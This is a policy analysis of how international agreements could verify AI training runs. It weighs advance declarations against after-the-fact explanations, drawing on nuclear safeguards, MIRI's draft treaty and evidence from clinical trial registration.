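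The argument might have been shorter if the deadline had been in the main agreement. The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness, because the expectation that developers estimate their compute before pre-training appears only in the non-binding guidelines. A developer that notified late could argue, as Iran did, that it had followed the original wording.

Inspectors visited Fordow in October 2009 and found that it matched the design Iran had given them, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. They could not confirm the plant's purpose by inspecting it. Iran called it a backup in case of a military attack on Natanz, but the agency still had questions about how it fitted into the country's nuclear programme. In a resolution reproduced by the United Nations (2009), the agency's board urged Iran to clarify the plant's purpose and the dates of its design and construction. The late notice made the agency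 less confident that Iran had no other hidden plants.

The dispute over Code 3.1 continues, and a resolution by the IAEA's board (2026) again stressed that Iran is legally obliged to apply the modified version. A declaration is also of little use if inspectors can't visit the site. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, shortly before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Seventeen months later, it had still not let inspectors see the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

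### How training runs differ

Chemicals, uranium and troops are easier to count than computations. Chemicals are also used up. A factory that turns thiodiglycol into ink no longer has the thiodiglycol, so inspectors who find enough ink have good evidence that the chemical was not made into a weapon. A trained model is not used up, so a company can use it to tutor students and also give a copy to a military laboratory. Evidence of the tutoring would not show that the laboratory had no copy. A statement of purpose would therefore be harder to check for a model than for a chemical, even if the wording were identical.

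Computing also leaves fewer traces. Inspectors can take samples from pipes and walls long after a plant has handled a chemical or enriched uranium. Chips that have finished a training run look the same as chips that have been answering customers' questions, so a verifier depends on logs and other records. In 2017, analysts could identify Russian units from open sources and compare their count with the official one, but they cannot identify the jobs in a data centre from outside.

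The deadlines would not transfer well to AI training either. An enrichment plant takes years to build, so a few weeks' delay in reporting it may not matter much. In the 10 days that a state has to answer a question about chemicals, the Colossus 2 data centre could perform about 3.8×10^26 FLOP, nearly four times the former US threshold. A 42-day notice period would give more warning, but it would begin before most developers have settled their plans, so many of the first notices would be wrong. The arrangement for chemicals suits training better, because developers could file a rough plan early and correct it a few days before the run starts.

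Modified Code 3.1 is a closer model for data centres than for training runs. A large data centre, like an enrichment plant, takes a long time to build and is hard to hide, and a state could report it when approving construction. But a data centre, unlike an enrichment plant, has several main functions, so a verifier that knew about the building years in advance would still need separate notice of each training run.

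States command their own armies and own most enrichment plants, but private companies conduct most of the largest training runs. This need not prevent an agreement, because governments can pass laws that make companies report to them, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But if a company hid a run from its own government, the government could unknowingly make a false declaration, and other states might not be able to tell whether it had lied.

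## What would proposed AI agreements require before a training run?

Some proposed AI agreements would put foreign inspectors in data centres before training began, so that other states would not have to trust a government's word about its companies' training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out the fullest plan of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI argues that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. The draft treaty would hold AI development well short of superintelligence, possibly for decades. Training runs above a low threshold could not start until US and Chinese inspectors had both agreed in writing.

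The United States and China would form the agreement's Executive Council, which could later admit other states. The council would oversee a technical agency, the Coalition Technical Body. Article IV sets rules for training runs according to their size. The last column below shows how long each run would take at the imagined data centre with 100,000 H100 chips.

| Size of run | Rule in the draft | Time at the imagined data centre |
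|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Under 4 minutes |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, written approval and monitoring | 4 minutes to 7 hours |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, unless a carve-out applies | Over 7 hours |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | Over 42 minutes |

The ban would start at a tenth of the training compute at which developers must notify the European Commission, so it would outlaw training nearly every model they now have to report. Grok 4 used about 500 times the ban's limit.

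Scher and colleagues call these numbers best guesses but give reasons for each. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so a hobbyist is unlikely to pass that threshold by accident, and models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless. The ban at 10^24 is just below the 3×10^24 that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025. The gap leaves a margin for better algorithms. The separate limit on further training deals with the 50 to 100 models that had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights, so governments can't stop people from running them but could stop large modifications.

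### What happens before the chips start?

Suppose a developer plans a run of 5×10^23 FLOP. Its government must report the run to the Technical Body before training starts. The report must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total compute. The Technical Body's staff examine the code and data under supervision, either at the training facility or through a secure system, and a log records their access. If they don't get enough access, the Technical Body can refuse the run for that reason alone.

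US and Chinese inspectors at the facility then check that the code uses only AI techniques on an approved list. Either country's inspectors can refuse the run or demand changes. Developers often adjust a run while it is under way, so the Technical Body also approves a set of small changes in advance, and the developer reports any it makes. A larger change would presumably need a new approval, though the draft does not state this.

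During training, the Technical Body can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. If it finds worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause until it considers the run safe. It can also pause a whole class of runs, so other developers using the same method could have to stop because of one alarming result. If a government discovers that a company has been hiding a run above the thresholds, it must halt the run and report it. This lets an honest government correct a false declaration.

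Article IV sets no minimum notice period, although the draft requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips between sites. A notice period matters less when a run needs prior approval, because a developer that files late has to wait. But the inspectors have no deadline, so approval could take weeks even for the run in this example, which would take about three and a half hours at the imagined data centre.

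Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits based on a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They also reject waiting until models look dangerous, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, and it is much harder to verify that nobody is using an existing model for dangerous work. On this view, even a complete and honest explanation after the fact comes too late.

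The argument depends on existing models being fairly safe. According to the draft, as of August 2025 these models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. If current models can do a large share of AI research, requiring approval for new training runs would not restrict that work. The draft also predicts that monitoring will become harder the longer governments wait.

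### When a stated purpose decides what is legal

A report does not have to include a statement of purpose, though the Technical Body can request any further documents it wants. Purpose matters much more for the draft's exceptions, which the Technical Body may make for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. An exception can permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under the agency's oversight, or create a presumption that the agency will approve a smaller one. The United States or China can veto any exception.

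Suppose a hospital group wants to train a model to read medical scans and an AI company wants to train a general assistant, each using 3×10^24 FLOP. The Technical Body could authorise the hospital group's run, while the company's would remain illegal. Neither the US scheme nor the EU's AI Act would make the legality of either run depend on its purpose.

Inspectors would have the code and the data, so they could check the stated medical purpose. They would expect to find data such as scans with radiologists' notes rather than billions of pages of general web text. A model that discusses symptoms with patients would be harder to judge because it needs broad language skills, so its training data could look much like a chatbot's. Elsewhere, the draft permits research on specific applications if it does not advance general abilities, but it gives no test for when a medical model has become a general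 one.

The purpose could also change after the run. Anyone with a copy of the scan-reading model could train it further with just under 10^22 FLOP, about 0.3% of the original compute, without reporting anything. Article IV does not state whether several small runs on the same model count together, as they do under the EU's cumulative threshold. The draft restricts research into training methods designed to evade its thresholds, and this restriction might cover deliberately splitting a run into smaller ones.

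### The presumption about unauthorised training

Article II of the draft requires the parties to assume that AI development is aimed at creating superintelligence if it violates the limits in Article IV and the Technical Body has not explicitly authorised it.

Without this presumption, a government could admit that a run took place but insist that the company was building a translation tool. Because Article I forbids states to seek superintelligence, an accuser would then need evidence of what the developer intended. The presumption means the accuser needs to show only the size of the run and the lack of authorisation.

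The presumption also covers runs with harmless aims. If a weather service trained a forecasting model with 2×10^24 FLOP without getting a carve-out, the parties would have to assume that it was trying to build superintelligence. A developer can offer the European Commission evidence against the EU's presumption of systemic risk, but Article II has no similar provision. The weather service's government could still explain the run under the draft's dispute procedure, which requires a state to acknowledge another state's concern within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days.

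The explanation could matter a great deal because Article XII allows states to respond to projects aimed at superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, by sabotaging, seizing or bombing the hardware. Any such action must be necessary and proportionate, so the presumption would not by itself justify a strike on a weather service. But it would settle in advance a fact that the accused state would want to dispute.

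It is less clear whether the presumption covers an unreported run of 10^23 FLOP. Such a run would break the duty to report, but the "limits" in Article IV could mean only the levels at which training becomes illegal. If so, the presumption would not apply to most breaches of the reporting rule.

### Approval and auditing in other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU*, a survey by Koopmanschap and Barten published in July 2026, compared the MIRI draft with seven other proposals. It found that four of the eight would have an authority approve large training runs in advance. These are the MIRI draft, Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and a study of verification by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford.

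The proposals without it are *Building the Pause Button* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, a study of verification methods by Akash Wasil and colleagues, and the works by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart described earlier. In the table, "audit" means a check on a declared run, such as repeating part of it.

| Proposal | Approval before training | Audit of declared runs | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above |
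|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Yes | Yes | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | Yes | No | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | Yes | Yes | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Harack and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No | No | Not specified | 10^25 FLOP |
| Wasil and colleagues | No | No | Not specified | Not specified |
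| Baker and colleagues | No | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Scher and Thiergart | No | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |

The even split understates how common prior approval is. Koopmanschap and Barten separately count licences built into chips, which appear in the proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart. Six of the eight proposals therefore include some form of permission before the chips can do the work. The four that specify no thresholds, including Harack and colleagues' study, focus on verification methods and are not complete agreements, so if one of them omits approval, that is weak evidence of opposition to it.

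In Koopmanschap and Barten's survey, approval determines in advance what may run on a chip, while an audit catches a false declaration afterwards. Three of the four proposals with approval also include audits. Koopmanschap and Barten think checks such as audits could make governments more willing to join, because permitted work can continue during the checks and monitoring costs less. Their survey has no category for statements of purpose.

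Under Miotti's or Aguirre's plan, a run the size of Grok 4's would be legal with a licence, while the MIRI draft and *Building the Pause Button* would ban it. Miotti and Aguirre also limit how fast a cluster may compute, Miotti to 10^19 FLOP a second and Aguirre to 10^20. If these limits apply to peak speed and chips run at 40% utilisation, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about eight years on the fastest cluster Miotti allows and about nine and a half months on Aguirre's. A speed limit could therefore give an authority months or years to notice an illegal run, even if nobody had declared it.

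### Secrets and vetoes

A company that reported a run under the MIRI draft would expose some of its most valuable secrets to rivals. The draft forbids inspectors from taking data out of the facility and requires protection against copying. But the Technical Body must also pass everything it receives, including reports that contain code and data, to the US and Chinese governments unfiltered. The draft does not explain how to reconcile these rules.

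Scher and colleagues list leaks as a drawback of their plan but consider them worth accepting because a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous. The list of approved techniques would somewhat reduce the harm from leaks. Runs could not use novel training methods, so a rival could not learn one from the code, though it might still learn from the data.

Armies and intelligence agencies have even more secrets to protect. For sensitive data centres, the draft allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. The draft acknowledges that this might look unfair to other states. Article IV has no similar exception for training, so a US intelligence agency that wanted to train a model using more than 10^22 FLOP would apparently have to let Chinese inspectors into the building.

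The paper also discusses the danger that governments could abuse their powers to monitor training and track researchers. It argues that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people could end up in control of superintelligence, and suggests that narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control could limit abuse. This argument will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence may come soon, since the monitoring would begin at once.

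The vetoes are harder to defend. Chinese and US inspectors could each block the other country's harmless runs for commercial advantage, though fear of retaliation might restrain them. A French company would need approval from both countries, but France would have no veto over US or Chinese runs unless it joined the Executive Council. A government could dispute a refusal before the council, where the US and China would both have to agree.

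Either of the two countries could also block a challenge inspection on its own territory, because inspecting a suspected site requires the council's consensus. Under the chemical weapons rules, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

Scher and colleagues reply that the structure reflects where power lies, since no agreement would work without both countries. Neither would rely on an international agency alone, so each would also use its own intelligence services to watch the other. Requiring consensus also makes it harder to weaken the limits under short-term pressure. These are good reasons to give both countries a veto over changes to the rules, but weaker reasons to give them one over each training run, which the Technical Body could judge against published criteria.

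### What if better algorithms overtake the thresholds?

According to figures that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train when the agreement begins would take 10^22 FLOP about four years and two months later. A developer could then train a model as capable as the ones first banned, without telling anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

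The draft restricts research into more efficient training as well as training itself. It acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argues that a limit on compute alone would let abilities keep growing through better algorithms. The Technical Body would also test models trained within the limits to check whether the thresholds should change. In an urgent case, its director-general could lower them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

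Lower thresholds make hidden training harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centres with the capacity of 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable from outside, largely because of their cooling equipment. One with 1,000 looks much like an ordinary commercial building, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. At 40% utilisation, the three would take about 3, 29 and 293 days respectively to reach 10^24 FLOP. A cluster small enough to hide in a container could therefore complete a banned run of that size in under ten months, and its owner would not report it in advance.

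The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by controlling the chips. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, states would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility, and they would update a register of these clusters at least every 90 days. Article IV would depend on that register being complete, because inspectors cannot approve or refuse a run on chips they don't know about.

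### What are governments proposing?

Governments have so far discussed much looser arrangements than those in the MIRI draft. MIRI describes a possible gradual route towards its draft, beginning with a joint US–Chinese declaration on responsible AI while each country starts to track AI chips and research. In the next stage, the two countries would set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs before they began. Once a year, they would also confidentially disclose the purpose and abilities of their most important AI systems, along with the hardware and the locations of data centres. The purpose would appear only in this yearly account, not in the notices before training. Verified limits and prior approval would follow later.

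In its *Summary* of the draft, MIRI responds to the objection that states lack the political will for such an agreement by arguing that many policies lack it until a crisis or near miss suddenly changes minds.

The United States and China have taken a step that resembles the secure channels in this plan. During President Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. A week later, Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent planned to propose a process for the two countries to notify each other if something went wrong. Public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,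 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

An incident alert is a form of after-the-fact explanation. A training run that went as planned would not trigger one, however large it was. The US government would struggle to give China advance notice of private runs, because it no longer requires companies to report their training plans. It would first need a domestic reporting rule or the companies' voluntary help.

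Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good. Britain is putting this agreement ahead of an AI law of its own, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

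The United States under Biden required developers to give notice before training, and the EU now does so for runs that a developer can foresee passing its threshold. Government proposals for states to notify one another before a run are harder to find. Neither the US–China channel nor the Manchester Compact, as officials have described them, includes such notice. Britain could still add it, since openness about risks might extend to planned runs, and its AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

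## Does a statement made in advance make a breach easier to prove?

A developer that declares a training run in advance commits to an account before it knows what evidence the verifier will have, while one that explains later can fit its account to that evidence. Advance declarations should therefore expose more cheating, but they also cast suspicion on honest developers whose plans have changed.

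Suppose a law forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the operator of the imagined data centre secretly uses all 100,000 chips for one such run throughout March. The electricity meter shows heavy use day and night. If an official asks why in April, the operator can answer that it ran hundreds of small experiments that month, which might look much the same on the meter. Under advance notification, the operator would have had to state its plans in February. If it had said the chips would serve customers, whose demand falls at night, the steady meter reading would contradict that statement.

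A careful operator could have declared the small experiments in February too, since it knew roughly what its electricity use would look like. Advance declarations work best against evidence that a cheat can't foresee, such as what an employee tells the verifier. Baker and colleagues suggest asking employees to check the declarations about their own work. An engineer who doesn't know that a run is illegal may still know that the declared number of chips is wrong.

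Philosophers of science have long argued over a similar question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory was built to fit it. According to *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Leibniz and Popper held this view, while Mill and Keynes rejected it. *State of the field* explains that in more recent versions, timing matters less than whether scientists considered the evidence when they constructed the theory. On that view, an official could gain some of the benefit of advance notification by asking every operator to explain its compute use in March without revealing what the meter showed.

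*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) presents a formal model of after-the-fact explanation, in which a persuader interprets data the listener already has, and the listener finds the interpretation more convincing the better it fits the data. According to the 2019 working paper of the same title, a wrong interpretation is often more convincing than the true one when the data contain a lot of randomness, because the truth then fits poorly. A dishonest operator that invents a reason for every spike in its power use may therefore be more convincing than an honest one that can't explain some of its spikes. The persuader's influence is limited in the model because interpretations that fit better also change beliefs less, but this would hardly hinder a dishonest operator that only wants the official to remain as unsuspicious as before.

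### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 developers subject to a rule are cheating. Under advance notification, the evidence later matches 80% of honest declarations and 30% of false ones. Under later explanation, it matches 95% of honest accounts and 80% of false ones. These figures are invented. Even for the narrower task of detecting training from power use, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found in April that no published study had measured how often the method raised false alarms.

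When a developer's account matches, the chance that the developer is cheating equals the number of cheating developers whose accounts match divided by the number of all developers whose accounts match. For advance notification, this is 30 ÷ (30 + 720), or 4%.

| | Advance notification | Later explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats whose accounts match | 30 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Honest developers whose accounts match | 720 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
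| Chance of cheating after a match | 4% | 8.6% |
| Cheats whose accounts don't match | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Honest developers whose accounts don't match | 180 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Chance of cheating after a mismatch | 28% | 31% |

A mismatch is slightly weaker evidence of cheating under advance notification, and under either rule most developers with a mismatch are honest. Advance notification helps because it produces a mismatch for 70 of the 100 cheats, compared with 20 under after-the-fact explanation, but it also puts four times as many honest developers under suspicion.

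The authority finds some of the extra cheats simply because it has more cases to investigate, 250 instead of 65. But an authority that relied on later explanations could also investigate 250 developers by choosing another 185 at random from those whose accounts matched. It would expect to find about 16 more cheats, or 36 in total. An authority using advance notification would find 70 with the same number of investigations, if each investigation uncovers the truth.

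If cheating were rarer, a mismatch would be much weaker evidence. With 1% of developers cheating, a mismatch would raise the probability that a developer had cheated to between 3% and 4% under either rule. The advantage also shrinks if honest developers often depart from what they declared. If only half of honest declarations matched the evidence, a mismatch would raise the probability of cheating from 10% to about 13%, and the authority would have 520 cases to investigate.

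### What clinical trials show

Medical researchers have declared their plans in advance for more than two decades. A clinical trial may measure many things, such as deaths, blood pressure and days in hospital, so researchers name a primary outcome, the main measure they will use to judge the treatment. Without a record of that choice, they could pick the primary outcome after seeing the results. If they tested a useless drug on 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect.

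A 1997 US law created the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers record a trial's purpose, design and outcomes. Since 2005, a group of leading medical journals has published trials only if they were registered before the first patient enrolled. The primary outcome makes a trial's purpose specific enough to check. The US and EU rules on training runs do not require developers to state a purpose that specifically.

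*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

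Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, they could have reported those trials as successes. This is the most direct support for the idea that registration stopped researchers from fitting their aims to their results, although it doesn't show that the earlier researchers had done so.

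Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the change. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. A lack of industry support was also unlikely to explain the change, because 23 of the later trials had industry money or medicines. Nearly all the treatments had been through earlier studies, which counts against the idea that researchers had run out of promising drugs. Better routine care was harder to rule out, because it leaves less room for a new treatment to help.

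Among the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's tables that counted deaths, heart attacks and other serious events, the fall is just as steep, from 7 out of 14 showing a benefit before 2000 to 1 out of 21 afterwards. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the later trials measured outcomes that are harder to improve. Many of the earlier trials measured changes in things like weight or the width of an artery, while most of the later ones counted serious events.

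A bigger problem is that twelve of the later trials received their first funding before the 1997 law, so their researchers had probably started work before they could register. Registration could still have stopped them from changing the primary outcome once they saw the results, but it was not a statement made before the trials began. Kaplan and Irvin warn that their design can't show that registration caused the change.

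Broader comparisons give weaker support. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) covered 322 trials of many treatments. Treatments looked about 19% more effective, on the measure used, in trials that researchers had registered late or not at all, but the range of uncertainty just included no difference. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favourable results in 89% of unregistered trials and 64% of registered ones. In acupuncture, however, *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* found no significant difference. Researchers reported a significant primary outcome in 58% of trials registered in advance and 51% of the rest.

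### Did anyone check the declarations?

Registration also lets outsiders compare a plan with what researchers later report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015, looking for a protocol or registry entry from before each trial began. It accepted any change that the researchers had disclosed, but still found discrepancies in 58 trials (87%). Trial researchers had correctly reported 76% of primary outcomes and had added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without saying that they were new.

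Each check took between one and seven hours, so a small team could catch many discrepancies. Getting journals to act on them was harder. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, but the journals published only 23, and two journals rejected every letter. Editors of the *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that planned outcomes can turn out to be unsuitable and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". This is a reasonable defence of changing a plan, but it doesn't justify hiding the change.

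Even when a declaration exists, researchers can later cite other documents to explain a discrepancy. In a companion paper, also called *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre and colleagues analysed 20 replies from researchers. One team cited an unpublished protocol that it said listed different outcomes from the registry. Another trial had several conflicting sets of outcomes in documents from similar dates, so its researchers could point to whichever suited them. To prevent this, a rule on training runs would have to state which document counts as the declaration.

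Undisclosed changes do not prove that researchers were hiding bad results. In eight earlier studies that Goldacre and colleagues cite, the changes favoured significant results in about half the trials. The timing of changes can also be suspicious. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* examined 51 trials with substantial changes to their registered outcomes. Researchers recorded 31 of the changes after they had finished collecting the main data and another 19 after publication. They left about 90% of the changes unexplained in both the registry and the published article.

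Outsiders could make a comparable check on training runs only if they could see the declarations. Goldacre and colleagues could check trials without anyone's permission because trial registries are public, but notices to the European Commission are not, and the BIS draft would not have created a public register either. The officials who receive the notices would have to make the comparison themselves. Medical researchers also rarely hide the existence of a large trial, because they need patients and usually want to publish, whereas a developer that trained an illegal model would have a strong reason to conceal the whole run.

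### When the missing notice is the breach

If developers must declare their runs in advance, an undeclared run breaks the rule whatever its purpose. An authority that finds one doesn't have to show what the developer intended, which is hard to prove. It still has to show that the duty covered the run, which takes more proof if the duty applies only to some runs.

| Rule | What the authority must show |
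|---|---|
| Ban on training for a certain purpose | Who conducted the run and what it was for |
| Duty to declare runs above a threshold | Who conducted the run, that it passed the threshold and that nobody declared it |
| Duty to declare every workload | That the operator's chips did work missing from its declaration |

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, gives a practical reason to require operators to declare every workload. He built a monitor that learns what a chip's declared work looks like from its electric current and raises an alarm at anything else. The alarm can't distinguish hidden training from an undeclared calculation unrelated to AI, so under a ban on certain training, it wouldn't show whether the operator had broken the ban. Kimpson points out that if the operator must declare every workload, anything undeclared is an anomaly by rule.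 But under the US scheme or the EU's AI Act, a developer can run any number of smaller workloads without declaring them, so an authority would still have to establish the size of the undeclared job.

Routine reports after the fact share part of this advantage, because leaving a run out of a compulsory report is also a breach, but the breach occurs later. Suppose an authority discovers a run in February, and the report for that quarter is not due until April. The developer has not yet broken any reporting rule, and if it learns of the discovery, it can include the run in the report. Under advance notification, it would have been in breach as soon as it started the run without giving notice. If the law only requires explanations on request, there is no breach until the developer refuses to answer or gives a false answer.

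The advantage disappears if the duty to declare itself depends on intention, as it would under the narrower reading of the EU's research exemption.

Proving that a developer failed to declare a training run also does not prove that the run was illegal. If the penalty for not filing is much lower than the penalty for an illegal run, a developer that has carried one out will prefer to be penalised for not filing. Existing and proposed rules reduce this incentive in different ways. The European Commission can designate a model that its developer failed to notify and backdate the resulting duties, while Scher and colleagues would presume that certain unauthorised runs were aimed at superintelligence. Baker and colleagues mention two options for developers or states that refuse to cooperate with a check. A rule could treat the refusal as a sign of a substantive violation, as nuclear non-proliferation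 rules do, or as a procedural violation in its own right.

### Honest mistakes and changed plans

Strict rules on declarations can catch people who have only made a mistake on a form. Kimpson gives the example of an operator that declares three kinds of work for its chips, after which inspectors record a sample of only one. The monitor will treat the other two as undeclared, even though nobody has cheated. In one test, he left idle time out of the recordings, and the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

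Even a well-prepared monitor raises false alarms. Kimpson's raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single chip. At that rate, the imagined data centre's 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. However, the test was too short to measure the rate precisely, and a verifier would probably combine readings from many chips. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but does not establish a violation.

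Plans also change for good reasons. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) examined a random sample of 292 trials at German university hospitals. In 55%, a primary outcome changed after the trial started, and 23% had a major change, such as dropping the outcome altogether. Dates change even more often. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* found that researchers changed the expected date for finishing the main data collection in 95% of 122 trials of drugs for COVID-19. If an AI rule treated every missed date as a breach, most developers would probably breach it.

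Earlier declarations need more corrections. In *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*, 20 of the 31 trials that researchers registered before recruiting patients later had major changes to their entries, compared with 11 of the 118 registered afterwards. Requiring notice of a training run months ahead would similarly lead to more wrong forecasts, and the authority would have more harmless mismatches to sort through.

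The usual remedy is to let developers amend their declarations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that amendments raise the share of honest developers whose declarations match the evidence from 80% to 90%, and the share of cheats whose declarations match from 30% to 40%. The authority would then have 150 cases to investigate instead of 250. It would catch 60 cheats instead of 70, but only 90 honest developers would come under suspicion instead of 180. The chance that a developer with a mismatch was cheating would rise from 28% to 40%.

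Amendments are only useful if developers must make them before they know what the verifier has found. A developer that could amend its declaration after receiving an official's questions could fit the new version to the evidence. A rule could require an amendment within a few days of a change in plan and refuse to count any that arrive after an inquiry begins. It should also make developers keep the old versions, because the latest version alone can hide earlier changes. Holst and colleagues found that in 14% of the trials they sampled, the latest registry entry matched the published article only because researchers had changed the entry. Of the 161 trials with any change, researchers disclosed the change in the article for only 2.

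A grace period, which gives developers extra time before a mistake counts as a breach, is easier to justify for correcting a declaration than for failing to make one. The Colossus 2 data centre could perform about 2.7×10^26 FLOP in seven days, so a week's grace for a missing notice would let a developer finish a run well above the former US threshold and declare it afterwards. A developer that admits its mistake before anyone asks could instead face a lower penalty, which would encourage honest developers to come forward without making late notice normal.

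### Declarations too vague to contradict

A developer can avoid mismatches by making a vague declaration, such as "one or more large runs this year", that almost any evidence will fit. In the invented example, if vague wording let 95% of both honest and false declarations match the evidence, the chance of cheating would stay at 10% whether or not the authority found a match. The declaration would still show that the developer had filed, but it wouldn't help the authority catch a lie.

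Vague declarations have caused problems in medicine too. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found that 27 of 312 registered trials in gastroenterology and hepatology had primary outcomes too imprecise to compare with the published results. Even with clearer wording, reviewers may disagree about what counts as a change. When Holst and colleagues compared registry entries with articles, their reviewers' agreement score was only 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

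Because compute is a number, an official can compare the estimate in an EU notice with the final total, leaving little room for argument about wording. But the notice need not give dates or a location, so evidence about when and where the chips were running can't contradict it.

A rule could deal with vagueness by listing the details every declaration must contain and limiting how wide a range a developer may give. The authority would treat a declaration outside those limits as incomplete, so a developer could not meet its duty with a statement that nobody could test. The limits would have to be looser for early filings, when a developer may not know its final compute to within a factor of two, and tighter by the time it books its chips.

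A statement of purpose can't be limited in this way, because asking a developer for more detail may only produce a longer list of possible uses. The authority would do better to ask about content, such as the main types of training data, because it could later show that those details were false.

### What to do about a mismatch

Because most mismatches in the invented example come from honest developers, an authority needs responses short of punishment. Baker and colleagues list five responses, in increasing order of severity, for a verifier with ambiguous evidence about compliance.

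The mildest response is a request for clarification. Baker and colleagues note that studies of arms control have recommended permanent consultative commissions, in which experts from each side meet regularly to sort out misunderstandings and technical violations. If a developer declared a run for March but carried it out in April, a short conversation and a check of the booking records might settle the matter.

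A clarification is an after-the-fact explanation, so a cheat can fit it to the mismatch. Suppose the authority asks each of the 250 developers with a mismatch under advance notification to explain it. Suppose also that, as before, the evidence fits 95% of honest explanations and 80% of false ones, regardless of what the developer declared earlier. If the authority dropped every case in which the evidence fitted the explanation, it would catch only 14 of the 100 cheats. It would catch 20 if it ignored the advance declarations and asked every developer for an explanation.

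An authority would be wrong to let the explanation cancel the mismatch. In this example, an explanation that fits should reduce the chance of cheating only from 28% to about 25%, while one that doesn't fit should raise it to about 61%. An authority therefore has good reason to ask for records that existed before the mismatch came to light, and to give little weight to an explanation without them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a proposed system that would timestamp fingerprints of a data centre's traffic so that the operator could later show that its declared work matched that traffic.

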